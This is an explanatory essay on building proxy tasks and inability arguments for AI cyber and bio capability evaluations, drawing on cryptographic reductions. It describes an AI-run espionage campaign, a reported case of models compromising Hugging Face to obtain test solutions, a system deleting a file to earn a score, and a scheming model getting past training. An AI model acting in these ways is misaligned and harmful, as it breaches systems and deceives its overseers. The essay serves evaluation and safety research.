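Evaluators often look for *bottlenecks*, but the word has two meanings. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) uses it for a stage of an attack that is especially hard for the attacker. The Google DeepMind team studied more than 12,000 cases of attempted AI use in cyberattacks and selected seven typical kinds of attack, including phishing and malware. To identify the bottlenecks, they used records of real intrusions and asked experts to estimate the relative cost of each stage.

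Looking for the steps that attackers find hardest is a good way to decide where AI would help them most and where defenders should spend their money. It is a poor way to choose a rule-out test, because attackers avoid hard steps whenever they can. Finding a previously unknown software flaw can take an expert months, which makes it a bottleneck in Rodriguez and colleagues' sense, but an intruder with a stolen password doesn't need to find one. Gemini 2.0 Flash, an early 2025 model, solved only 1 of the 12 hard challenges in their test set. That suggests it would not have made the hard steps much easier, but it doesn't show that an attacker using it would have needed those steps.

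Schneier's analysis of PGP, a program for encrypting email, shows that an attacker may not need to complete the hardest step. An attacker can read an encrypted message without breaking the encryption, by recording the password as the user types it or photographing the screen after the user has decrypted the message. Yet users worried about whether their encryption keys were long enough. If evaluators had tested whether models could break the encryption, every model would have failed, and the evaluators would have learned almost nothing about whether the models could read people's email.

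### An espionage campaign with ordinary tools

A real campaign shows what a test of the most costly skill could miss. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a group that Anthropic identified as Chinese and state-sponsored used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies. Anthropic detected the campaign in September 2025. It confirmed a handful of successful intrusions and estimates that the AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work.

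According to Anthropic, the operation relied "overwhelmingly" on open-source tools that security testers already use, and very little on custom malware or advanced exploit development. Once inside, the AI collected passwords and other credentials and used them to move through the networks. If evaluators had seen the model fail to invent a new kind of exploit, they might have concluded that it couldn't run an espionage campaign, although this one barely needed that skill.

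Skill with exploits still played a part in the campaign. The model found flaws in the targets and wrote attack code tailored to them. A model that could not write any working exploit code would have had a harder time, at least in the intrusions that began this way. The test should therefore measure whether a model can adapt known methods, because the campaign mostly didn't involve inventing new ones.

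In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) later compared the group with other users whom Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity. They studied 832 accounts and gave the espionage group the highest possible risk score, even though it used 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk users. The group differed in how it had an AI agent link the techniques into a whole operation. This supports testing whether an agent can keep a long plan on course.

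However, the model did not have to do all of the planning. The group had built software that tracked the attack's progress, decided when to move to the next phase and combined results from different sessions. People approved the main steps, such as going from scouting to attacking. They also checked the model's results, because it sometimes reported passwords that did not work. An evaluator who left the model to remember everything itself might have seen it lose track and wrongly concluded that it couldn't take part in a long attack.

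So a step can be necessary for the harm without the model having to do it. In the running example, the agent has no human accomplice but may have planning software, so the evaluators should provide that software in the test. If the threat were a human hacker using AI, the evaluators also couldn't assume that the model had to move through the network itself. Only 54 of the 832 banned accounts used AI to do this. Most used it for other work, such as writing malware, which a model could help with even if it couldn't move through a network.

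### Routes that nobody has listed

Every version of this argument can fail if the tree is missing a route. Barnett and Thiergart require that success at the proxy be necessary for the dangerous task. They think developers may be able to justify this for misuse by people, as long as evaluators understand the possible attacks as well as attackers do. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, they add that evaluators must be better than attackers at finding and exploiting the routes. Evaluators can probably outdo amateurs but may not match a state with secret expertise. Testing a version of the model without safety training can give evaluators an advantage, but they lose this advantage if attackers steal the model or the developer releases it openly.

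Barnett and Thiergart don't see how anyone could justify the condition for AI systems acting on their own. People can at least imagine what other people might try, but an AI system might cause harm in a way that requires none of the skills people would need. For example, a language model also trained on genetic data might identify biological threats that human experts have missed. In July 2026, OpenAI models compromised Hugging Face's systems to obtain test solutions, according to CSIS. Their operators had not intended this route to a better score.

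Evaluators can argue that a step is necessary without listing every route if they start from the goal. For example, an agent stealing a file from a company has to obtain a copy and get the contents out, even if it breaks in with a completely new kind of attack. But almost any agent can copy and send a file, so it won't fail a test of those steps. Moving through a guarded network is harder, but it is also easier to imagine a way around it. Evaluators have to look for a skill that the model lacks and that an unknown route would still be likely to require.

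It also takes skill to invent a new route. An agent that can't use a flaw after someone has pointed it out is unlikely to discover a form of attack that no security specialist has thought of. It could do so only if its abilities were extremely uneven. This argument is strong when a model is weak at everything related to the threat, but much less convincing when the model fails one proxy and does brilliantly elsewhere, or has unusual training data, like the genetic data in Barnett and Thiergart's example.

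Goemans and colleagues handle unknown routes separately. They test a model for conventional cyberattacks, which resemble past ones, and rely on monitoring after release to catch novel ones. If a novel attack appears, the developer revises the safety case and, in an emergency, takes the system offline. They acknowledge that an attack could do its damage before anyone responds, and that a developer has strong commercial reasons not to withdraw a product. A developer also cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded. Monitoring is therefore reasonable for attacks that cause limited harm at first, but not for a single attack that would be catastrophic.

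Barnett and Thiergart are right that nobody can prove that a proxy is necessary for everything an autonomous system might do. A safety case can still use a skill that nearly every route needs if the miss rate includes an allowance for unknown routes. A small allowance seems reasonable for a weak model, but nobody has a good basis for choosing one that small when a model outperforms experts in related areas. In that case, the developer should rely on something other than inability.

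### Hands-on laboratory skill

In biology, the main dispute is about physical laboratory work, a skill that AI models don't have. Making a biological weapon requires this work, and sceptics argue that people can learn it only by doing it. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, discuss this *somatic tacit knowledge*, or physical know-how that is hard to put into words. If every route to a weapon requires it and a model can't teach it, then the model can't turn a novice into a serious threat, however much biology it can explain.

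The sceptics have a plausible case. A person who has read every biology textbook may still contaminate samples or be unable to work out why an experiment failed. Weapons development also requires repeated physical testing, even with a better design. CSIS describes research from August 2026 in which scientists used AI to design the complete genomes of viruses that infect bacteria. They made and tested nearly 300 designs, and 16 worked. The project needed experts, specially trained models and extensive laboratory screening. A trial with novices also found no significant benefit from using mid-2025 models to complete a series of laboratory tasks.

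Others think that much of this knowledge only seems impossible to express. Jasper Götting of SecureBio, a non-profit that tests AI models for biological risks, suggested in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* that people call such knowledge tacit because they can't hold all the scattered pieces in their heads without years of experience, whereas a language model can. He was explaining how an OpenAI model had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on a written troubleshooting test. His argument is good for diagnosing a failed experiment but less convincing for physical skills such as keeping one's hands steady. Ho and Berg add that expert virologists don't seem to consider physical skill much more important than the other obstacles.

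Robots could also do some of the work. Transformer notes that cloud laboratories, where customers have robots run experiments for them, are starting to reduce the need for hands-on skill. As of early 2026, however, many biological engineering tasks were still too complex to automate fully.

The strongest objection to treating hands-on skill as a bottleneck is that many people already have it. Most of the biosecurity experts Transformer interviewed worried more about sophisticated actors, such as a disgruntled researcher, than about novices. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) includes biological misuse among the activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* reports that the cases involved scientific researchers, whose work could have helped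 develop biological weapons. Such researchers may not need a model to teach them laboratory technique.

People disagree in a similar way about equipment. Ho and Berg quote virologists who say that suitable laboratories are expensive and hard to acquire unnoticed. They reply, on behalf of the more worried side, that quite a lot of people already have access to such a laboratory and that some routes may not require one.

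Something other than skill or knowledge may also be what usually prevents attacks. The United States awards nearly 10,000 doctorates in biological and biomedical sciences each year, yet biological attacks are extremely rare. Steph Batalis of Georgetown University told Transformer that there have been fewer than a couple of dozen cases in history, which makes it hard to tell whether knowledge is the real barrier. In 1995, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo attacked the Tokyo subway with sarin, a nerve agent it had made, but spread it ineffectively. The attack killed 14 people when it might have killed hundreds or more. A test of whether a model could help make sarin would not have covered help with spreading it, which this group needed most.

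Much of the dispute depends on which actor people have in mind. Almost every route requires somebody to do physical work, so hands-on skill is probably close to necessary for the harm. But the model has to supply that skill only if the actor lacks it. If a model can't help novices do laboratory work, that is evidence that it can't make them dangerous, but almost no evidence about how much it could help a trained virologist. To assess that, evaluators would have to test the model on something the virologist can't already do.

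## Building the easier task and arguing that it is easier

A proxy task can be easier than the threat task on average, meaning that more models pass it, or easier for every model, meaning that any model able to do the threat task could also do the proxy. An inability argument needs a proxy that is easier for every model. If T is the set of models that can do the threat task and P is the set that can do the proxy, the claim is

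**T ⊆ P**

Every model in T is also in P. A model that fails the easier task but passes the harder one is an *order violation*, and every violation adds to the miss rate.

### Five ways to make a task easier

Evaluators can make the threat task easier by testing only part of it, giving the agent hints or tools, removing the people trying to stop the agent, or accepting a less complete result. These changes usually help the agent, but any of them can make the task harder.

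Part of a job can serve as the easier task because an agent that completes the whole job also completes its parts. In *HealthAdminBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 completed 89.7% of the steps in healthcare office jobs but only 51.9% of the whole jobs. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* describes the same pattern in hacking, where models often do single tasks well but fail when they have to link them.

A part of a task is easier than the whole only if the agent gets at least as much time and computing effort, and at least as many attempts, for the part. *CT0* (2026) reports two sets of results on the Cybench hacking challenges that illustrate the danger. GPT-5.5 solved 27 of 33 whole challenges when it had three attempts at each and up to 300 actions per attempt. When researchers split challenges into guided questions and allowed one attempt on a small budget, the strongest comparison model answered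 only 56.1% of the questions correctly. The tests cover different sets of challenges, so the figures don't measure the effect of the budget. But an evaluator who saw only the score on the parts could easily underestimate what models can do with the whole.

The agent also needs whatever it would have gathered in the earlier steps. An intruder halfway through a network has notes, passwords and a rough map. If evaluators start an agent at the halfway point without these, its task is harder than the intruder's.

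The part of an attack chosen as the easier task should also exclude steps that some attackers could skip. In April 2026, the AI Security Institute (AISI) found that Claude Mythos Preview could not complete Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on industrial control equipment. AISI warned that this did not necessarily mean the model was bad at attacking such equipment, because it had got stuck on ordinary computer systems earlier in the exercise. AISI reported that a newer version of the model later completed the exercise in 3 of 10 attempts. The original failure was some evidence about attackers who have to get through those ordinary systems, but very little about attackers who already have access to the equipment.

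A hint may not make a task easier, even for an agent that can ignore it. *AgentCyberRange* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested six AI systems on eight simulated company networks. The systems were given only a starting address, the address and a map of the network, or both plus details of known weaknesses. The details helped all six. GPT-5.5's average success rate, for example, rose from 31.7% to 46.3%. But the map without these details lowered the average for four of the six. Three of those drops were under two percentage points and may be chance, since results varied a lot between runs. The fourth was Claude Opus 4.7's, from 15.0% to 10.6%, although the researchers had excluded 12 of its runs because it refused to continue.

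Other experiments also found that extra help doesn't always improve an agent's performance. In *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* (2026), a hint to consider the order of steps in household tasks changed six agents' success rates by between -2.8% and +5.2%. Adding a worked example helped most of them but lowered one agent's success rate from 89.7% to 85.3%. *A Systematic Survey of Agentic Skills* (2026) describes an experiment with more than 120 hacking challenges in which written instructions brought no statistically significant gain. The proposed explanation is that the agents could already learn what had gone wrong from error messages, so the instructions mostly took up space. In *HackWorld* (2025), giving agents a structured description of a web page as well as a screenshot helped some and hurt others, and left the average at 3.24%.

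If a hint might make the proxy harder, evaluators can run the task with and without it, allow the full number of attempts for each version, and count a success in either as a pass. They should also check what a real attacker would know. At its most generous level, *CyberGym* (2025) gives the agent the patch for a software flaw, but real attackers can also get the patch once the software maker publishes it. If the threat involves flaws with public patches, providing the patch only makes the proxy equal to the threat, and withholding it would make the proxy harder than the threat.

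Giving an agent tools helps if it can also use its own. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) describes an agent that failed web challenges because its network tool was not designed for interactive web sessions. In one of Liu and colleagues' networks, GPT-5.5 failed to break into a machine when it used a standard attack toolkit, then succeeded in another attempt by writing its own attack code. If the evaluators had required it to use the toolkit, they might have concluded that it couldn't break in.

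Removing the defenders usually makes a network much easier to attack. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) ran an AI attacker on the same networks with and without AI defenders. On networks of 6 and 30 machines, the most effective defence cut the attacker's success from 100% to zero. On a more complex company network of about 20 machines, the attacker gained control of 11 machines in about four hours without a defender, but only 6 in about twelve hours with one.

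Yet the defender on the more complex network also helped the attacker. When the defender changed the passwords, the monitoring system recorded its commands, and the attacker read the new passwords there. Even without a defender, the attacker had got in partly through the monitoring system, which still had its factory passwords, and had not exploited any software flaws. An evaluator who removed the defenders by deleting their monitoring system would therefore have removed a route that the attacker used. Resetting a network can also remove something that would help an attacker. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) saw one AI model save time by building on an earlier model's intrusion, which it couldn't have done on a freshly reset machine.

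Lowering the standard for success makes the proxy easier if everything that would count as success in the real attack also counts in the test. Liu and colleagues' test of web applications doesn't meet this condition. It credits agents only for flaws on a prepared list, but they also found real flaws that weren't on the list and that an attacker could use, including a previously unknown one in the popular program ComfyUI.

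Unplanned shortcuts do less damage to a rule-out test than to a rule-in test. Gekker and colleagues describe an AI system that had to produce output identical to a certain file. It deleted the file, produced nothing and earned a nearly perfect score. Gekker and colleagues advise evaluators to map every output that would pass, so that they know the test is at least as hard as intended. This mapping is essential for a rule-in test. In a rule-out test, a shortcut makes a pass less informative but leaves a failure at least as convincing, because the agent failed despite having an extra way to pass.

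### Grounds for saying that a proxy is easier

The strongest ground is *construction*. Evaluators start from the threat task and change one thing at a time, arguing at each change that any agent able to do the old version could do the new one. If each link holds, the whole chain does:

**T ⊆ P₁ ⊆ P₂ ⊆ … ⊆ P**

Here P₁ is the set of models that can do the task after one change, P₂ after two, and so on. Cryptographers can sometimes prove such links mathematically, while evaluators usually have to argue for them in words. A critic can still attack a particular link, which is much easier than disputing a general claim that the proxy seems easy. Building the proxy this way doesn't show that the evaluators described the threat correctly. If they didn't know that attackers could buy a certain tool, the chain starts from a task that is harder than the real one.

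The next best evidence is how past models performed. If many models have tried both tasks and none has passed the harder one while failing the easier one, that is direct evidence of which task is easier for models. But nobody has results for the real attack, so evaluators must substitute a harder test, and a new model may not follow the old pattern. Barnett and Thiergart note that there are no good methods for determining whether one capability will arise before another. They expect a model to manage basic programming before it can write complicated code with a hidden back door, but say that even this can't be rigorously justified at present.

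The third kind of evidence is how often people succeed at each task and how long they take. These measurements can show that one task is harder than another for people with a given background, and they predict models' results fairly well over a wide range of tasks. *ai task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity* orders hacking tasks by how long people take, from commands that take under a minute to contest problems that take hours, and fits curves for models' chance of success at each length.

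Ranking individual tasks by how long they take humans can give a badly wrong order of difficulty for models. In *Cybench* (2024), the fastest human team solved a problem called Urgent in four minutes, but all eight models failed it, even with guidance through the steps. Two other problems took the fastest teams six minutes, yet five models solved one and six solved the other. Human times can also mislead for reasons unrelated to skill. Gekker and colleagues point out that a team may quickly see how to break a code, then wait hours for a computer to try all the keys.

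These models are old, but newer ones show the same unevenness. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) tested agents on office and other computer work. Of the tasks that take a person more than two hours, 76.3% were hard for the agents, but so were 44.4% of those that take less than half an hour. Only 11.1% of these short tasks were easy for the agents. Conversely, *The Shared Word* (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of the Dutch word puzzles for which all three human answers were wrong.

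People and models find different things hard. People are slow at arithmetic and remember little of what they read, but they can easily use an unfamiliar interface. Economists use addition in experiments because it takes people effort, but models in *Artificial Effort* (2026) scored 100% on it. The models did poorly at tasks that require visual search, such as counting zeros. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) suggests that the mismatch grows as models get better at reasoning, so human labels of difficulty may become more misleading.

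An expert's unsupported opinion that one task is easier than another is the weakest ground for the claim, because experts' sense of difficulty comes mostly from how hard tasks are for people. *What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task* (2026), a guide to writing tests for agents, acknowledges that even experienced reviewers misjudge these tests. A model may easily do something that takes a person days, yet an interactive menu on a text screen can stop it completely. Experts are more useful for saying what an attack requires and what attackers already have, which evaluators need to know before they can build a proxy.

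### From risk model to threshold in the cyber template

Goemans and colleagues' template shows how these grounds enter a safety case. It goes from a general claim, that a system poses no unacceptable cyber risk, to particular test scores:

1. *Risk model.* The developer starts from one of the easiest risk models, here the technical non-expert who uses the AI system to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure.
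2. *Proxy tasks.* The developer chooses two sets of capture-the-flag challenges, contest problems in which the solver has to obtain a hidden string. One set tests finding flaws and the other tests exploiting them. A challenge might ask which file contains a flaw, then which lines of code.
3. *Threshold.* The system must not raise the non-expert's performance to that of a cybersecurity apprentice. AISI uses "apprentice" for tasks that need roughly one to three years' experience, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. To find the score that corresponds to this level, the developer tests non-experts and apprentices who have only internet search.
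4. *Evaluation.* The developer runs the system on its own, with occasional human help, or with people using it, and argues that the scores stayed below the threshold despite adequate elicitation.

The choice of set-up in the last step can change the answer. In a RAND study, people using chatbots from August 2025 almost never solved the harder hacking challenges, even with eight hours. Sperisen and colleagues then gave the same challenges to Claude Code, running on two models from early 2026, and it solved each in under an hour with little guidance. The newer models and the agent software may both have contributed. The failures of people using chatbots were weak evidence of what a novice with an agent could do a few months later. Under the template, developers should consider agents separately for this reason.

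The template doesn't make clear whether the system must score low on both sets of challenges or only one. It should have to score low on both, because an attacker who can't find new flaws can still exploit published ones.

Goemans and colleagues offer two ways to justify the challenges. Passing them may require doing tasks similar to necessary steps in the attack, or passing them may otherwise strongly predict success at tasks essential for finding flaws. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) is closer to the first, since it describes agent tests as activities that might be necessary to carry out a threat.

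A challenge that resembles a necessary step must also be no harder than that step. Contest problems may be harder, because organisers write them to test skilled teams, whereas real infrastructure may run old software with well-known flaws. Evaluators can deal with this by building a challenge from the step itself and making it easier.

A test that only predicts success at an attack is much weaker evidence for ruling out a capability, because it may not test anything the attack requires. Gekker and colleagues criticise evaluators for using contest problems with little connection to security, such as searching a maze. Like contest mathematics, the maze problem might predict hacking ability, but a model could fail it and still be dangerous.

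If the challenges are too hard, apprentices would also score lower on them, which would lower the threshold and partly correct the problem. This works only if models are at no greater disadvantage to apprentices on the challenges than in the real work. For example, a model that handles the contest's software badly could score below an apprentice but still be better at attacking infrastructure.

In their template, Goemans and colleagues also list objections to their own argument. Some attack methods may be secret, commercial pressure may affect the choice of tasks, and combined scores may not reflect everything a model can do. For example, a model that fails most challenges but solves every one involving a particular type of flaw could threaten any company whose software has that flaw. Other objections concern elicitation. Some people have reasons to keep improvements secret, a government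 may have better private data for training the model to attack, and a scheming model might get past further training after a sudden jump in ability. Goemans and colleagues suggest conservative thresholds and outside review of the tasks. Their list doesn't include the possibility that a challenge is harder for the model than the attack it represents.

Experiments with volunteers may not reproduce the motivation and constraints of real attackers. AISI's *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments* says that the argument is good for systems with low enough capabilities, but that confidence in it should fall as scores approach the threshold.

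### Why prediction is not an order of difficulty

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* proposes a more systematic way to validate proxies for studies of harmful uplift. Researchers would describe each task with 18 numbers, for properties such as its complexity, the knowledge and tools it needs, and how easily others could detect it. A formula would then turn two tasks' numbers into a similarity score. The researchers would measure uplift on many pairs of proxy and target tasks and check how well uplift on the proxy predicts uplift on the target. They would start with targets similar to the proxy, then extend the findings to dissimilar ones.

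The paper sets two different standards for acceptable prediction. The main text suggests an R² above 0.25, which means that the proxy accounts for more than a quarter of the variation in the target and corresponds to a correlation of 0.5. The appendix recommends a minimum correlation of only 0.25. It then estimates the chance that a proxy with similarity S will meet the standard:

P(valid | S) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β₀ − β₁S))

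In its worked example from biology, the similarity S is 0.78, β₀ is 0.75 and β₁ is 1.59, which gives an 88% chance. The values of β₀ and β₁ are invented for illustration, and they would give even a proxy with zero similarity a 68% chance, so the result is not yet evidence about real proxies.

The larger problem for a rule-out test is that similarity and correlation stay the same when the proxy and the target are swapped, so neither can show which task is easier. Even with a correlation of 0.5, a model that scores one standard deviation below average on the proxy has about a 28% chance of scoring above average on the target, assuming scores on both tasks follow a bell curve.

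The table below compares two invented proxies on 100 models, 10 of which can do the threat task.

| | Easy proxy | Predictive proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models that pass | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Harmless models that pass | 80 of 90 | 2 of 90 |
| Correlation between passing and being dangerous | 0.11 | 0.78 |
| Miss rate | 0% | 20% |
| Dangerous models among those that fail | 0 of 10 | 2 of 90 |

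Under either of the paper's standards, researchers would reject the easy proxy and accept the predictive one. That is right for predicting which models are dangerous, because most models that pass the easy proxy are harmless. But the easy proxy is better for ruling out danger, because no dangerous model fails it, while two fail the predictive one. Researchers could adapt the proposal to rule-out tests by counting how often a proxy showed no uplift when the target showed a lot.

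### Constructing the practice network

In the running example, the evaluators begin with an exact copy of the company's network, including its security team, and consider only the routes that pass through the network. They then make one change at a time.

| Change | Why it should help the agent | How it could backfire | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start the agent on a machine inside the network | It doesn't have to break in | A real intruder might arrive with better access or useful notes | Provide the best access and notes that any listed way in would give |
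| Remove all but two machines | It has less to search | The other machines might have held passwords or an easier path to the file | Provide a working password for the machine with the file |
| Remove the security team | It doesn't have to hide | The team's records might have helped | The same password replaces what the records could have revealed |
| Point out the known flaw and the password | It doesn't have to find them | It might spend all its effort on the flaw | Also run the task without mentioning the flaw |
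| Install attack tools and planning software | It doesn't have to write its own | The tools might not suit it | Let it install or write others |
| Accept reading the file as success | It doesn't have to get the file out | A strict checker might reject an unexpected method | Accept any method that obtains the random string |

Reading the file instead of taking it is the safest of these changes, because an agent has to gain access to the contents before it can send them anywhere. Removing machines is the riskiest, because the evaluators may not know everything the agent could have found on them. The password is a good replacement only if an agent that could use those other paths could also log in with a password, which seems very likely but is a judgement.

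The evaluators might also want to cut the run from a week to two hours to save money. The smaller task should take less time, but its construction doesn't guarantee that two hours is enough. They should either allow the full week or show that longer runs don't produce more passes.

Before relying on a model's failure as evidence, evaluators can ask security specialists to describe an agent that would succeed on the company's network but fail on the practice network. This is more useful than asking them whether the practice task looks easy. If a specialist describes a plausible agent, such as one that can control machines only through a program missing from the practice network, the evaluators add that program and ask again.

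## What reductions in cryptography and complexity theory offer as a model

If specialists can't describe an agent that would rob the company but fail on the practice network, evaluators know only that nobody has thought of one. Mathematicians can sometimes prove that no such counterexample exists. They use a *reduction*, a proof that anyone with a solver for one problem can turn it into a solver for another.

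### Which way a reduction runs

Suppose a host has five guests and wants a photograph of three who all know one another. Her friend is good at a different problem, which is choosing two people to send home so that no two of those left are strangers. The host tells him that the strangers are Ana and Ben, Ben and Cy, and Cy and Dee. He sends home Ben and Cy. Ana, Dee and Eve are left, and no two of them are strangers, so they are the three the host wanted.

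The same method works at any party. To find k people who know one another among n guests, the host asks the friend to send home n − k. If he correctly reports that this is impossible, no such group exists. Computer scientists say that the photograph problem *reduces to* the sending-home problem, and write

**photograph ≤ sending home**

The symbol means "is no harder than, apart from the work of converting one problem into the other". Anyone who can solve the sending-home problem can solve the photograph problem, so anyone who can't solve the photograph problem can't solve the sending-home problem either. Richard Karp used this conversion in a 1972 paper that linked 21 well-known problems in the same way.

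Both party problems belong to NP, which Recht (2026), in *Your Bank Account Remains Secure*, describes as the problems whose answers a computer can check efficiently. Whether computers can also solve all of them efficiently is the question called P versus NP, and it was still open in December 2026, according to Eisele (2026), in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* Karp's conversions are useful anyway, because they compare two problems without settling how hard either one is. Evaluators need the same kind of comparison. For an inability argument, they would have to prove

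**proxy ≤ threat**

For a rule-out test, the proof has to show how to turn a solver of the threat task into a solver of the proxy. People easily get this backwards because mathematicians call it reducing the proxy to the threat. Suppose an evaluator argues that any agent able to read the practice file could rob the company with a little more work. If that is true, passing the proxy is alarming, but an agent that fails it might still be able to rob the company, so the argument supports only a rule-in test.

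### Two ciphers

*A Method for Obtaining Digital Signatures and Public-Key Cryptosystems* (Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, 1978) introduced the cipher now called RSA, which lets people publish their encryption key without revealing their decryption key. The public key contains an exponent e and a number N, the product of two large primes. To encrypt a message x, written as a number, the sender calculates x^e, divides by N and keeps the remainder. Anyone who can factor N, meaning find the two primes, can decrypt the message.

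Suppose the threat task is decrypting and the proxy is factoring the modulus N. If factoring reduces to decrypting, then somebody who can't factor N can't decrypt either. Nobody has proved this reduction for RSA, but Rabin (1979) proved it for a cipher of his own in *Digitalized Signatures and Public-Key Functions as Intractable as Factorization*.

In its simplest form, Rabin's cipher squares the message and keeps the remainder after dividing by a number n, again the product of two large primes. To decrypt, an attacker has to find a square root, meaning a number whose square leaves that remainder. There are usually four. Anyone with access to such an attacker can factor n as follows:

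1. Choose a random number k, square it and keep the remainder.
2. Give the remainder to the attacker, who returns one of its square roots.
3. Subtract k from that root and find the largest number that divides both the difference and n.

For example, let n be 77 and k be 10. The square of k is 100, which leaves a remainder of 23 when divided by 77, and the square roots of 23 modulo 77 are 10, 32, 45 and 67. If the attacker returns 45, the difference from k is 35, and the largest number that divides both 35 and 77 is 7, one of the two primes. If the attacker returns 32, the same calculation gives 11, the other prime. An answer of 10 or 67 doesn't help. The attacker sees only 23 and can't tell which root was the starting point, so each attempt works half the time. Anyone who can break Rabin's cipher can therefore factor, so someone who can't factor can't break it.

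This method fails for RSA because each encrypted number has only one root, so the attacker returns the number the tester started with and the difference is zero. Whether breaking RSA yields a way to factor is still a major open problem, according to *Breaking RSA Generically Is Equivalent to Factoring, with Preprocessing* (Dachman-Soled, Loss and O’Neill, 2024).

There is evidence on both sides of whether breaking RSA is as hard as factoring. *Breaking RSA May Not Be Equivalent to Factoring* (Boneh and Venkatesan, 1998) considers a reduction like Rabin's for RSA with a small exponent, which would be a program that factors N with occasional help from an RSA attacker. The paper gives a procedure for removing the requests to the attacker one at a time, leaving a program that factors N on its own. So if such a reduction existed, factoring would already be easy. The result covers only programs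 that make few requests and, after the first answer, only do arithmetic with the numbers and check whether results are zero. A reduction that manipulates individual digits could still exist. The paper also notes that known attacks by Håstad and Coppersmith decrypt some small-exponent RSA messages without factoring N.

Aggarwal and Maurer (2009), in *Breaking RSA Generically is Equivalent to Factoring*, found evidence that breaking RSA is as hard as factoring. They studied attackers that add, subtract, multiply, divide and test whether two numbers are equal, but never look at how the numbers are written. They showed how to turn any such attacker that breaks RSA into a method of factoring. An attack on RSA that avoids factoring would therefore have to use the digits. Dachman-Soled and colleagues extended this result to attackers that can prepare without limit before seeing the key. They also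 note that some problems are hard for attackers that ignore the digits but easy for attackers that use them, although they doubt that this affects RSA.

These results are compatible. Boneh and Venkatesan limit what the converting program may do and let it see only the attacker's inputs and outputs. Aggarwal and Maurer instead limit the attacker, and their converting program uses the attacker's individual steps. Brown's paper, which proves a related result for a narrower class of attackers, has a section on why it doesn't contradict Boneh and Venkatesan's.

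Factoring looks necessary for reading other people's RSA messages, but in nearly 50 years mathematicians haven't proved that it is, even though they can define the cipher in one line. Most proxy tasks have the same problem. Moving through a company's network looks necessary for robbing the company, but evaluators shouldn't expect to prove it, because a company is much harder to define than a cipher. They therefore have to allow for a model that fails the proxy task but could rob the company another way.

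### How much work the conversion adds

A reduction is *tight* if the conversion adds little work. Rabin's reduction takes about twice as many steps as the attacker, plus a small amount of arithmetic. If the attacker takes an hour to decrypt a message, the tester can factor n in about two hours on average.

Rabin also considered an attacker who can decrypt only 1 message in 1,000. The tester can still factor n by trying one random number after another, but this takes about 2,000 times as long as one attempt, or 83 days if an attempt takes an hour. Suppose experts are certain nobody can factor n in 30 days. That rules out an attacker who can reliably decrypt messages in an hour, but not one who spends an hour on each message and decrypts only 1 in 1,000.

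In general, if the conversion multiplies the work by L, then

**failing the proxy with budget B rules out only threat solvers that need less than about B ÷ L**

For an AI agent, the budget includes time, computing effort and number of attempts. Suppose evaluators worry about an agent that could rob the company in 1 attempt out of 100. If they can show only that it would do at least as well on the practice network, it might succeed there 1 time in 100 too. Ten attempts would then all fail about 90% of the time, and the evaluators would miss the capability. They can justify fewer attempts by showing that their changes made the task much easier.

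Theorists often describe how fast the work of solving a problem grows with the problem's size, but leave out how much work it actually takes. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how fast the work of solving a type of logic puzzle called 3-SAT must grow, illustrates the difference. On October 26, 2026, OpenAI announced that its model had refuted the conjecture, and the next day Anthropic published a refutation by its own model, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). Many proofs that other problems are hard had assumed the conjecture, so they lost their premise. Yet Szeider (2026) calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm tries every possibility unless the puzzle has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, which is more than any computer could store.

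In November, Anthropic announced a quantum attack on module lattices, the mathematical structures behind several new encryption standards. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of cryptographers, explains that the attack gains its advantage as one dimension of the problem grows. The standards keep that dimension fixed at 256 and increase security in another way. Even against their smallest versions, the attack would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations, making it much slower than known attacks. Aaronson (2026), in *Now It Can Be Told*, agrees there is no imminent danger but warns that researchers often improve such figures.

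An evaluator makes a claim about a particular model with a particular budget. A proof that the proxy becomes easier than the threat once networks are large enough would not support that claim if the company had 200 machines and the proxy only became easier at a million.

### From sampled tests to every target

A problem is hard in the *worst case* if no efficient method solves every instance of it, and hard in the *average case* if no efficient method solves more than a tiny share of randomly chosen instances. Ciphers need average-case hardness, because a cipher that protected only a few messages would be useless. Rabin observed that even 1% of easy cases would be an unacceptable commercial risk, since a forger could have a computer search for useful messages among them. He proved that if nobody can factor a given key n, nobody can decrypt even 1 in 1,000 of the messages encrypted with it.

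Evaluators test an agent on a sample of networks, but an intruder can search for a company that the agent is able to rob. If the agent could succeed on 14% of the networks from which the evaluators draw their tests, it would still fail on all of 20 randomly chosen ones about 5% of the time.

Samples are much more informative when a problem is *random self-reducible*, meaning there is a way to turn any instance into a random one and then turn the random one's solution back into a solution of the original. RSA has this property for messages under the same key. For example, let N be 55 and e be 3, and suppose an attacker wants to decrypt 13 but has a method that works only on some numbers. The attacker picks 2 as a multiplier and multiplies 13 by 2³ to get 104, which leaves a remainder of 49 when divided by 55. If the method works on 49, it gives 14, and halving that gives the original message,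 7. If it doesn't, the attacker tries another multiplier.

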